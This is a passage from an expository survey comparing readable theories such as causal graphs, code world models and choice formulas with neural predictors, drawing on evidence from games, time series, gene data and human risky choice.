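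Ten variables allow too many graphs to list, so a learner has to sample them. Markov chain Monte Carlo can do this by changing one arrow at a time, but it risks getting stuck, as it does with programs. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to build graphs. A generative flow network starts with no arrows, and at each step it either picks an arrow to add or stops. Training adjusts these choices until the probability of producing each graph is proportional to the graph's prior times its marginal likelihood.

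If the posterior probabilities for two variables are 0.2 for no arrow and 0.4 for an arrow in each direction, the network should stop immediately 20 per cent of the time and otherwise add either arrow with equal probability. Larger graphs are harder because the network can add the same arrows in different orders. It can build a graph with three arrows in six ways, and the probabilities of all six have to add up to that graph's posterior probability. Deleu and colleagues found that the approximation was accurate on graphs small enough for them to compute the exact posterior. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) uses a single network to sample both the graph and the strengths of its arrows.

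An opaque network samples the graphs, but each graph is readable. Bengio and colleagues proposed this division between theories and inference for Scientist AI.

### How hard learning and inference are

Finding the highest-scoring graph is NP-hard. A method that could do it quickly for every data set would also quickly solve tens of thousands of other problems with no known fast method. Whether such a method can exist is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The guarantee for GES is consistent with this because it covers only data from a graph without hidden causes and doesn't limit the length of the search. When the connections are dense, the number of possible moves at a single step can grow exponentially with the number of variables, according to *Finding Optimal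 Bayesian Networks* (2013).

Calculating probabilities from a known graph is also NP-hard in general, but it is easy when the graph is close to a tree, as measured by its treewidth. To find the treewidth, researchers first connect all the direct causes of each variable to one another and drop the arrowheads. A tree then has treewidth 1, and a variable with 30 direct causes makes the treewidth at least 30. The standard method's running time grows linearly with the size of the graph but exponentially with its treewidth. For yes-or-no variables, a treewidth of 3 requires tables with 16 entries, while a treewidth of 30 requires tables with about 2 billion.

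In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) argued that low treewidth is also necessary, because no algorithm could handle arbitrary graphs of high treewidth in polynomial time. Their proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate refutation. The 2010 theorem is still valid as a conditional statement, but its condition is false, so it no longer rules out any algorithm. Its conclusion could still be true. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out, a false hypothesis doesn't make the results derived from it false.

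Other evidence still supports the conclusion. In *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha showed that for yes-or-no variables, no family of graphs with growing treewidth allows inference in time polynomial in the treewidth. They assumed that NP-hard problems stay hard even when each input size can have its own algorithm, and they assumed a conjecture about grids inside graphs, which mathematicians have since proved. Their sharper estimates of how fast the running time grows relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and are no longer supported.

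The refutation doesn't make inference faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Can a system that only observes learn causes?

Critics of Scientist AI object that a system that never acts can't find out what causes what. The survey is a simple case, since more responses would not distinguish its three graphs. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves a general version. It sorts questions into three levels: what people observe, what happens when they intervene, and what would have happened otherwise. Data from one level almost always leave questions at the higher levels open. If a system needs to experiment to learn causes, Bengio's plan to build a capable scientist that does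 not act faces a serious problem.

A system can learn from experiments without performing them, because the report of a randomised trial contains data from an intervention. This only helps with questions that someone has chosen to test, so a purely passive system would still depend on people to run the decisive experiments. The system can also assume that causes come before their effects and that people's causal language is usually right, but these assumptions are less useful. Timing does not exclude hidden common causes, and a system that relies on human descriptions may learn little that people didn't already know.

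Bengio accepts in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that even infinite observational data can fit several causal models, and he proposes that the system keep all of them. In the survey, a learner that kept only X ← Y ← Z would predict that imposing stress leaves the rate of bad sleep at 50 per cent, whereas averaging the predictions of all three graphs gives 70 per cent. Under Bengio's rule for actions, which is more cautious than averaging, the system rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts serious harm. If bad sleep counted as serious harm, the system would not impose stress, because two of the three graphs predict a rate of 80 per cent.

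This reply deals with overconfidence but not with ignorance, so a doctor who wants to know whether treating stress would improve sleep still needs the experiment. The rule can also block useful actions, because a single mistaken theory that the data can't exclude is enough to reject an action. The number of theories to keep also grows quickly with the number of variables. If ten variables are all connected to one another, 3.6 million graphs are equivalent.

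The reply also depends on the system keeping the true graph. Bengio regards missing theories as the most serious kind of error, because a network that gives a theory almost no probability will almost never sample it and so won't discover the mistake. He proposes searching more widely than the current posterior suggests and including every theory in the scientific literature. The system could still miss a theory that people have also missed, such as one with a common cause nobody has thought to measure.

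## Programs and graphs against neural predictors in games, time series and biology

Games, economic records and living cells are a broader test of readable theories than handwriting is. They range from games whose exact rules fit on a page to systems that nobody fully understands.

Few of the comparisons directly measure the difference in predictive accuracy. In games, the usual baseline is a neural network that learns which action to take but doesn't predict what will happen next, so the scores reflect planning and exploration as well as prediction.

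### Video games learned from scratch

An agent called EMPA learns a video game by working out its rules. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, call the approach theory-based reinforcement learning. EMPA writes its theories in a domain-specific language for simple arcade games. A theory lists how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what ends the game. For a game about catching butterflies, it might amount to this:

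```
butterfly: moves at random
player touches butterfly: butterfly disappears
butterfly touches cocoon: cocoon disappears
WIN if no butterflies remain
LOSE if no cocoons remain
```

With ten kinds of object, the language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ theories, so picking one takes about 125 bits. EMPA considers 14 kinds of interaction, so observing one collision can supply up to 3.8 bits. A few dozen well-chosen collisions could therefore, in principle, identify the theory. EMPA chooses collisions by planning routes that bring together kinds of object it has not yet seen touch. It then plans with the single most probable theory.

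Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games, each with four to six levels, and recruited 300 people to play the same games. They also tested two deep reinforcement learning systems, which use a neural network to learn by trial and error how valuable each action is. The table compares EMPA with one of these systems, Double DQN, which had up to a million steps per game.

| Game | EMPA | Double DQN |
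|---|---|---|
| Bait | All five levels within 1,000 steps | Two levels in 250,000 steps, then no more |
| Zelda | All levels within 500 steps | Four levels in 100,000 steps, then no more |
| Zelda with three keys | All levels within 2,000 steps | Reached the third level after 800,000 steps, then got no further |
| Butterflies | All five levels within 1,000 steps | Four levels in 20,000 steps, then no more |

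Efficiency was the share of levels won multiplied by the number of levels won per step. On 79 of the 90 games, EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. The other network, Rainbow, was no better on average.

The readable format accounts for only part of this difference. EMPA's theories use a subset of the language that defines the games, so a correct theory was nearly always available. EMPA also received a list of objects and their positions, so it never had to recognise anything in an image. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its planned exploration with mostly random actions, it failed on about as many games as the networks did. The networks were still acting at random during the first 1,000 steps, and people had usually finished by then. Tsividis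 and colleagues did not present the networks as serious models of human learning, and they left open whether their own approach would work in a world that its language fits less well.

### World models that language models write

WorldCoder (2024) replaced the specialised language with Python. A language model writes a program with one function that computes the next state of the world from the current state and the agent's action, and another that computes rewards. The language model repairs the program when it contradicts something the agent has observed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finished program is fast because it makes predictions without calling the language model again. In small early tests, WorldCoder learned two grid-world tasks, according to *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024). *CASSANDRA* (2026) notes that WorldCoder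 assumes the same action in the same state always has the same result.

Larger games need longer programs, and a language model struggles to repair one long program that has to explain everything. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had the language model write hundreds of short programs instead, each about one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". Each program $p_i$ gives probabilities for the next observation $o$, and the model multiplies them together:

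$$p(o) \propto \prod_i p_i(o)^{\theta_i}$$

The weights $\theta_i$ come from fitting the recorded play. Suppose one program gives "moves left" a probability of 0.9 and "stays still" 0.1, with a weight of 1. Another gives the reverse, with a weight of 0.5. The combined odds for moving left are 9 × (1/9)^0.5 = 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. A program that gives every outcome the same probability doesn't change the odds. The method deletes programs whose weights fall close to zero, so a bad guess by the language model has little lasting effect.

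Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on two Atari games. In Pong, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key worth 100 points. They also built a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a rearranged version of Montezuma's Revenge with more enemies. The deep reinforcement learning method was PPO, a standard choice.

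| Agent | Experience | Pong | Pong, three balls | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | Under 1,000 frames of demonstration, up to 3,000 steps | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | Same | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

With little experience, the programs did best on all four. On Pong, PPO overtook them after more than a million steps and finished 29 points ahead. On Montezuma's Revenge, PPO never found the key, because random play almost never reaches it and the network gets no reward to learn from. PoE-World was less reliable than its scores of 100 suggest. In a separate count, it reached the key in five of nine tries in the original game and four of nine in the rearranged one.

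PoE-World predicted the whole next observation correctly on only 31 per cent of randomly chosen frames from Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 10 per cent for WorldCoder. A model can evidently be wrong about most frames and still be good enough for planning. PoE-World's model also took over 4,000 lines of code. A reader can check any one rule in it, but working out what hundreds of weighted rules predict together is much harder.

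In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) applied code world models to board and card games. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of each game in English and records of five games played with random moves. Gemini wrote the rules as Python and revised the code until it reproduced the records. A standard search program then used the code to look ahead, running 1,000 simulated games before each move. The search program's main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, with the same rules and records.

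The search program beat or matched Gemini in nine of ten games, four of which the researchers had invented so that Gemini could not have seen them. In the five games without hidden information, it also played about as well as a search program that used the true rules. Some games were much harder to learn, as measured by calls to Gemini. Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, took between four and five calls on average, and an invented card game called Hand of War took 144. Gin rummy used all 500 allowed calls, and the code still got between a fifth and a quarter of test transitions wrong. Lehrach and colleagues attribute this to the game's scoring, which has several interdependent stages. The code still did not lose to Gemini at gin rummy, mainly because Gemini often failed to produce a legal move.

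These results show that language models can translate a rulebook into code, but the evidence is less encouraging when there is no rulebook, as in science. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, removed one rule from the description of a small war game. The rule was a tiebreak that decides about 2.5 per cent of games between random players but half of the games between competent ones. The resulting code could pass every test on recorded games and agree with the true game on over 98 per cent of the states its own planner visited. Yet a planner using this code won only 40 per cent of its games against a planner with the true rules, when an even match would have given 49.5 per cent. Adding examples of the missing rule in action didn't help, because the language models never inferred the rule.

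If a rule affects a share $r$ of random games, the chance that it affects none of $N$ recorded games is $(1-r)^N$. For a rule that affects 2.5 per cent of games, that chance is 88 per cent with five records and 8 per cent with 100. Aguilar Martín found that records of competent play can be far more informative. In another game, designed to have a flaw of this kind, replacing one of 2,000 random games with a game by a good player exposed the error.

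### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and has to discover the rules, the goal and the effect of each action. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need on a first attempt. In March, the best language models scored below 1 per cent.

Writing a game's rules as a program was one of the first methods that worked on ARC-AGI-3. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had a coding agent keep a Python model of each game, test it against everything observed so far, simplify it, and plan inside it. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 58 per cent on the 25 public games and completed 15 of them. By July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3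 Public*, had reached 99 per cent with Claude models and a similar method. They raised the score a little by using a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and keeping the better result.

Rodionov's follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), comes closest among studies of games to measuring how the required format affects performance. One version of the agent only had to describe its theory of the game in English, although it could still run short scripts. A second also had to maintain the theory as a program. A third also had to simplify the program regularly. The fourth also had to check that the program reproduced all 4,096 cells of every recorded frame, and it was given templates and checking tools. The table shows each version's score on the 25 public games, in per cent.

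| Language model and reasoning effort | English | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| Average cost, millions of weighted tokens | 78 | 74 | 151 | 195 |

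Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four rows, and by about two points on average across all four. Requiring a checked program raised it in every row, by about seven points on average, but cost two and a half times as much as the English version. Rodionov ran each game only once per cell, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance. The checked version also had templates that the others lacked, so the checking may not explain the whole gain. Using a better language model mattered more than any of these requirements. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, the English version scored 96 per cent and the checked program scored 99, using more than three times as many tokens.

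All of this evidence comes from public games, which may have been in the newer models' training data. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results on games that are not public. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent for $26,000 when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. When the test preserved its internal reasoning between steps, in a form unreadable to outsiders, it scored up to 99.9 per cent for $19,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with GPT-5.6. The setup that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning also compressed long conversations, so the 37-point difference can't be attributed only to the limits of readable notes, but it suggests that the notes left out a lot that the model was using.

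ARC Prize also reports that Astra, without being required to, turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent with preserved reasoning in December.

Systems that use far less compute also do well with written theories. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs an open language model on one graphics card for nine hours, without internet access. The agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and its best entry scored 75.6 per cent on the public leaderboard.

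The best game players are now neural networks trained on a large part of what people have written, including a great deal of code. Because of this training, they need few actions in a new game, and they often express what they learn as rules. The 2021 comparison between programs and networks that had no prior training has therefore become hard to define.

### Time series and tables

For economic records, the readable theory is usually a short formula for how values at different times relate to each other. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, and its kernel $k(s,t)$ gives the covariance between the values at times $s$ and $t$. A kernel for monthly data with a steady trend and a yearly cycle could be

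$$k(s,t) = a\,st + b\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\sin^2(\pi(s-t)/12)}{\ell^2}\right)$$

The first term produces straight lines. The second is largest when $s$ and $t$ are a whole number of years apart, so it produces a pattern that repeats every twelve months. Adding or multiplying simple kernels gives new ones, so kernels form a small programming language whose programs people can read as descriptions such as "trend plus yearly cycle".

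*Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (2019) introduced a general way to search such languages. A grammar with probabilities defines both the language and the prior over programs. A Markov chain then rewrites parts of a program at random, and the paper proves that under certain conditions the chain converges to the posterior. Researchers can use the resulting collection of programs to make forecasts and to examine the structure of the data. If 80 of 100 sampled programs contain a yearly cycle, the probability that the series has one is about 80 per cent. The system also handles tables, using a second language to describe the relationships between columns.

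In *Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery*, Saad, Patton and colleagues (2023) present AutoGP, which uses sequential Monte Carlo to keep many candidate programs at once and revise them as more of the series arrives. It was between 10 and 100 times faster than earlier searches through the same kind of theory. On 1,428 economic series, its forecasts and the ranges around them were more accurate than those of widely used statistical and neural methods.

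Outside games, this is the clearest case of readable theories outperforming neural predictors, partly because the data sets are small. Twelve years of monthly figures is only 144 numbers. A network with thousands of weights can fit those in many different ways, whereas "trend plus yearly cycle" has only a few parameters. Short series also keep the search practical. The search has to repeat the standard Gaussian process calculation for every program it considers, and the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of observations, from about 3 million for 144 observations to a trillion for 10,000.

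Newer neural methods avoid the shortage of data by first training on a huge number of other data sets. Amazon's forecasting model Chronos (2024) was trained partly on artificial series generated by combining kernels at random, much as AutoGP's prior does. TabPFN, a network for tables, was trained on millions of artificial tables generated from random structural causal models. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that TabPFN predicted better than carefully tuned conventional methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows, and took seconds instead of hours.

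AutoGP's results predate both networks, so they don't show whether searching for a program still gives better forecasts. The networks' success only partly counts against programs and graphs, because their developers used readable theories as a prior and trained each network to predict as though it had averaged over them. This resembles the arrangement Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI, except that the user sees only the forecast, not the theories that support it.

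### Genes

A cell contains thousands of genes that raise or lower each other's activity, and biologists have long drawn these influences as arrows in a graph. With the gene-editing tool CRISPR, a laboratory can suppress one gene in each of many thousands of cells and measure how active the other genes are. Each suppression is an intervention that can settle the direction of an arrow, so in theory the data are ideal for learning a causal graph.

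*CausalBench* (2022) tests graph-learning methods on more than 400,000 measurements of this kind. Nobody knows the true graph, so the benchmark checks the predicted graphs against the interventions. If a method draws an arrow from one gene to another, suppressing the first should change the activity of the second. The benchmark also estimates how many real effects each method misses.

Methods that used the interventions did no better than those that used only ordinary observations, and methods based on causal theory did no better than those without it. Both findings contradict the same methods' results on simulated data. This fits Reisach and colleagues' finding that common simulations reveal the direction of the causal arrows.

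One possible reason the interventions didn't help is that the format is wrong for cells. Genes often regulate each other in loops, for instance when a gene suppresses itself through a second gene, and a causal graph can't contain a loop. CRISPR may also suppress a gene only partly, and single-cell measurements miss many of the molecules present. The methods may also have used the information poorly, which would be a fault in the search rather than the format.

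NOTEARS is also hard to run on many genes, because it repeats its check for loops at every step and the work of each check grows with the cube of the number of genes. A thousand genes require roughly a billion operations per step, and the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes require about 8 trillion. Researchers can split the genes into groups and learn a graph for each, but this rules out any arrow between groups. Splitting 1,000 genes into 20 groups of 50 excludes about 95 per cent of the pairs.

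Neural predictors have also had trouble with gene perturbation data. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep networks, five of them pretrained on large collections of cells. One task used cells in which researchers had increased the activity of either one of 100 genes or one of 124 pairs of genes. The networks were trained on the effects of all the single-gene changes and half of the paired changes, and had to predict the effects of the remaining pairs.

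The simplest competing method added together the effects of changing each gene alone. If raising gene A increases another gene's activity by 1.0 on a logarithmic scale, and raising gene B increases it by 0.5, the prediction for raising both is 1.5. None of the networks beat this rule. The rule can't predict that two genes reinforce or cancel each other, so the networks had either failed to learn such interactions or lost as much accuracy elsewhere as they gained. For genes whose changes were absent from the training data, the networks did not consistently beat a linear model, or even the average effect of the other genes.

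The additive rule is a very short, readable theory, and on this task it predicted no worse than the neural models. But the comparison doesn't favour programs or graphs in particular, since nobody had to search a hypothesis class to find the rule. The comparison also provides little evidence about how cells work. Most genes barely respond to most changes, so a rule can achieve a low average error without explaining the few strong effects that biologists care about.

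### Machines with known causes

When a method for learning causal graphs fails on data from cells, researchers can't easily tell whether its assumptions, its search or the measurements are at fault. Simulations have known answers but can be misleading. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled devices, a tunnel for light and a tunnel for air, in which software sets some variables and sensors measure others. The physics is well understood, and Gamella and colleagues checked their causal graph of each device by experiment. Researchers can therefore test a method on real, noisy sensor data and compare its output with the correct answer.

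In the light tunnel, a method can miss an obvious cause. Light passes through two polarising filters, and the share that gets through the second is $\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. All of that light passes at 0 degrees, half at 45 degrees in either direction, and none at 90. Suppose an experimenter sets the angle at random between −90 and 90 degrees. The brightness then depends heavily on the angle, but the correlation between them is zero, because turning the filter either way has the same effect. A version of the PC algorithm that tests for correlation would remove the arrow between them, and a version of greedy equivalence search that assumes linear effects would never add it.

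More data would not help, because the hypothesis class contains no theory in which brightness falls on both sides of zero. A neural predictor could learn the curve from examples, and a program search could find it exactly from very few measurements if its language included the cosine. The devices are also used for symbolic regression, which searches for formulas of this kind.

### What decides which approach predicts better

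A good language gives program search an early advantage over neural networks that shrinks as the networks get more data. The clearest example is Pong, where programs learned from a minute of demonstration beat a network trained on 100,000 steps of experience. The programs' rules for how the ball and paddles move were only approximate, though, and a network trained on millions of steps could learn what they left out. If the language can express the exact rules, as EMPA's nearly always could, a network can at best match the programs.

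Exact rules matter most when predictions build on each other. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time gets 20 steps in a row right about 82 per cent of the time, and one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time does so only 36 per cent of the time. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports that checked programs stayed exact over 20 steps and on inputs far outside the usual range, while the errors of a language model and a small trained network accumulated. The paper limits this claim to worlds whose rules someone can write down in symbols, and leaves raw images to learned models.

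Every success for programs in games depended on input that was already divided into objects or grid cells, or on a separate step that found the objects. EMPA received its objects as a list, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of coloured cells on a grid. PoE-World needed a program to find the objects in each Atari frame, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair that program by hand for each game, so they tested only two. Nobody has written a short program that recognises a skull in a photograph, so neural networks or people identify the objects instead.

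Continuous motion causes trouble even when the measurements are already numbers. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) tested code world models on a simulated robot arm with two joints. With each of three language models, the baseline methods produced code that moved the arm's fingertip as a free point instead of calculating its position from the joints. Such code can fit single steps very well. If an arm with one joint and a length of 1 turns by 0.05 radians per step, and the code moves the fingertip in a straight line, the fingertip is only about 0.1 per cent too far from the joint after one step, but 41 per cent too far after 20. A search that scores programs on their next-step predictions would therefore score this program almost as well as the correct one.

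A program can also generate training data for a network. PPO took a million steps to play Pong better than chance, but only 200,000 when it first trained inside PoE-World's model of the game. *World-Time Compute* describes a similar gain for a language model trained on simulated worlds written as code and tested on worlds it had not seen. Stanek and Murali used their tree-generating programs in the same way. In each case the program made up for a shortage of real data, and the network could then learn regularities that the program had missed. But the network made the final predictions, so a reader can no longer work them out exactly from the program.

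## What readable theories of human choice lose in prediction

Human choices are noisy, so even the best possible theory will often predict them wrongly. If 70 people out of 100 accept a gamble and 30 refuse it, no theory that uses only the prizes and probabilities can be right about everyone. A poor score can mean that the theory is bad or that people choose differently from each other, and measuring how much accuracy a theory loses by being readable requires separating the two.

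### Completeness and the predictive gap

Completeness, a measure closely related to the predictive gap, comes from Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*. It is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive rule that a theory captures:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

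Here $E$ is the average prediction error, the naive rule is something like a coin flip, and the best rule is the most accurate one possible with the same inputs.

Suppose 90 per cent of people accept one gamble, 60 per cent a second and 30 per cent a third. The best rule predicts these percentages, and a theory that predicts 80, 60 and 40 does slightly worse.

| Rule | Predicted acceptance, per cent | Negative log-likelihood |
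|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50, 50, 50 | 0.6931 |
| Theory | 80, 60, 40 | 0.5558 |
| Best possible | 90, 60, 30 | 0.5363 |

The theory's completeness is 0.1373 / 0.1568, or about 88 per cent, and it falls short of the best rule by about 0.02 nats per choice. Nearly all of its remaining error comes from disagreement between people, which no rule with these inputs could predict.

Nobody knows the best rule for real data, so Fudenberg and colleagues estimate it with a lookup table. The table stores the average response to each problem in the training data and predicts that average for the held-out responses. This works if many people answer the same few problems, but it fails for long records of learning. In the two-button task, each choice has four possible combinations of button and outcome, so 20 choices can produce about a trillion histories, and hardly any history occurs twice. Researchers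 then have to use a neural network's predictions in place of the best rule's. If the network misses a predictable pattern, completeness comes out too high and can exceed 100 per cent.

Fudenberg and colleagues found that cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people judge risks, was 95 per cent complete in predicting the values people put on lotteries. Its mean squared error was 67.38, a figure that is hard to interpret on its own. The best model they tested of how people try to imitate random sequences was only 24 per cent complete. With the same inputs and experiments, a new formula could therefore predict the imitated sequences much better, but the lottery values hardly any better. Adding an input, such as a person's earlier choices, could lower the best achievable error and make a theory that ignores that input less complete.

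A theory can also be complete because it is flexible enough to fit anything, so *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) measures restrictiveness alongside completeness. *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains that restrictiveness depends on how well a theory can approximate made-up data sets. A theory that fits made-up data as closely as data from real people has not identified anything specific to people.

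The usual completeness score uses a theory's best-fitting parameters. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version that averages the theory's error over a stated distribution of parameter values, so a theory that allows many badly fitting values scores lower. The marginal likelihood penalises flexible programs for much the same reason.

### A ladder of theories about gambles

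Most classic theories of risky choice give each gamble a value and predict that people tend to pick the gamble with the higher one. For a gamble with outcomes $x_i$ and probabilities $p_i$, the value is

$$V = \sum_i u(x_i)\,\pi(p_i)$$

Expected value uses the outcomes and probabilities as they are. Expected utility theory adds a curve $u$ for how much each outcome matters to the person. Prospect theory also adds a curve $\pi$ for how heavily each probability counts. A coin flip to win $100 or lose $50 has an expected value of $25, but it is worth nothing to someone who counts losses double. A ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning $1,000 seems worth $30 instead of $10 to someone who treats that chance as 3 per cent.

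Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier data set. They then trained neural networks under a series of constraints, each weaker than the last. In the most constrained version, a network learned only the curve $u$, and the expected utility formula supplied the rest of the theory. The next version also learned $\pi$. These networks are still readable in practice, because a network with one input and one output is a curve that anyone can plot. With enough data, the learned curves predicted choices better than every formula theorists had proposed for those curves.

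A third version could calculate a gamble's value in any way that didn't depend on the other gamble. The last version was an ordinary neural network that took both gambles as input and returned the probability of choosing the first. Accuracy in the table is the share of problems in which a version correctly predicted which option most people chose.

| Theory | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned curve | 81.41 |
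| Prospect theory with learned curves | 82.33 |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15 |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81 |

The unconstrained network beats learned prospect theory by about 2.5 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the last step, which let the value of one gamble depend on the other. Peterson and colleagues used this context effect, a finding about people, to build a theory that was easier to read than the network.

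The mixture of theories has two utility curves and two probability curves. One utility curve weights gains and losses equally, and the other gives more weight to losses. One probability curve is a straight line, and the other overweights small probabilities. Two neural networks take both gambles as input and determine how to blend the curves. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the theory uses neither the curves nor the networks, and predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse gamble. Measured by squared error, the mixture predicted choices in new problems as well as the unconstrained network did, and needed less data to do so.

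The remaining 0.66 points can understate how much predictive accuracy a readable theory loses, because the mixture is only partly readable. Anyone can plot the four curves, but the networks that blend them are opaque. Peterson and colleagues could say roughly what the blend depended on. For the utility curves, the best predictors were the largest outcome, the smallest outcome and the spread of the outcomes, but this description doesn't provide a rule that reproduces the networks' behaviour. If the restricted format bans trained networks, the mixture doesn't qualify, and the relevant gap is the 2.5 points for learned prospect theory, whose curves someone could copy into a short program.

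The gap also appeared only with a lot of data. With only as many problems as earlier experiments had used, theories written by people tended to predict better than the machine-learning models. Cumulative prospect theory also beat the older version of prospect theory on small samples but fell slightly behind it on large ones. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychological theories may have stayed simple because the data could not support more complicated ones. All their problems gave exact prizes and probabilities, so the results don't cover risks described in words.

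### Noise from the participants

The participants in the 2021 study were online workers, some of whom may have paid little attention. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) compared the online data with a laboratory study of 446 people and 150 problems. They trained models on one data set and tested them on the other. The table gives the square root of their reported mean squared error, in percentage points. This measures how far a typical prediction was from the share of people who chose an option.

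| Model | Error on laboratory data | Error on online data |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST, a psychological theory developed for the laboratory data | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Network trained on laboratory data | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| The same network with added noise | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Network trained on online data | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| Random forest with psychological inputs, trained on online data | 12.0 | 10.1 |

Each network did much worse on the other data set. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since both predicted held-out problems from their own data set well. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the two groups of people had behaved differently. The difference was clearest in problems where one gamble was better, meaning that for any amount, it gave at least as high a chance of winning that amount or more. In the laboratory, between 84 and 100 per cent of people chose the better gamble in nearly all such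 problems. Online, the range was 62 to 97 per cent.

To explain the difference, Thomas and colleagues wrote a small probabilistic program around the laboratory network. One parameter is the share of people who guess at random, which was fitted at 27.6 per cent. The other is a factor, fitted at 0.62, that shrinks the log-odds of everybody else's choices towards zero. If the laboratory network predicts that 95 per cent of people will choose a gamble, the factor lowers this to 86 per cent, and the guessing lowers it again to 76 per cent. These two readable parameters removed more than half of the difference between the laboratory network and the networks trained on the online data.

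This makes the gap that Peterson and colleagues measured harder to interpret, but it doesn't remove the gap, because they fitted every theory to the same noisy choices. A theory that can pull its predictions towards 50 per cent for the right gambles will do well on such data, even if it explains nothing new about how attentive people weigh risks. The mixture's fixed probability for obviously worse gambles may have helped for this reason.

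The last row of the table shows that a random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted the online choices better than the unconstrained network when the forest's inputs included quantities from psychological theory. The network's accuracy is therefore not an upper limit on how well these choices can be predicted.

### BEAST and the prediction contest

In BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), the psychological theory in the table, people combine each gamble's expected value with the results of a few imagined draws. Some draws follow the stated probabilities. In others, people treat all outcomes as equally likely, consider only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, or focus on the worst case. In prospect theory, by contrast, people transform the outcomes and reweight the probabilities along fixed curves.

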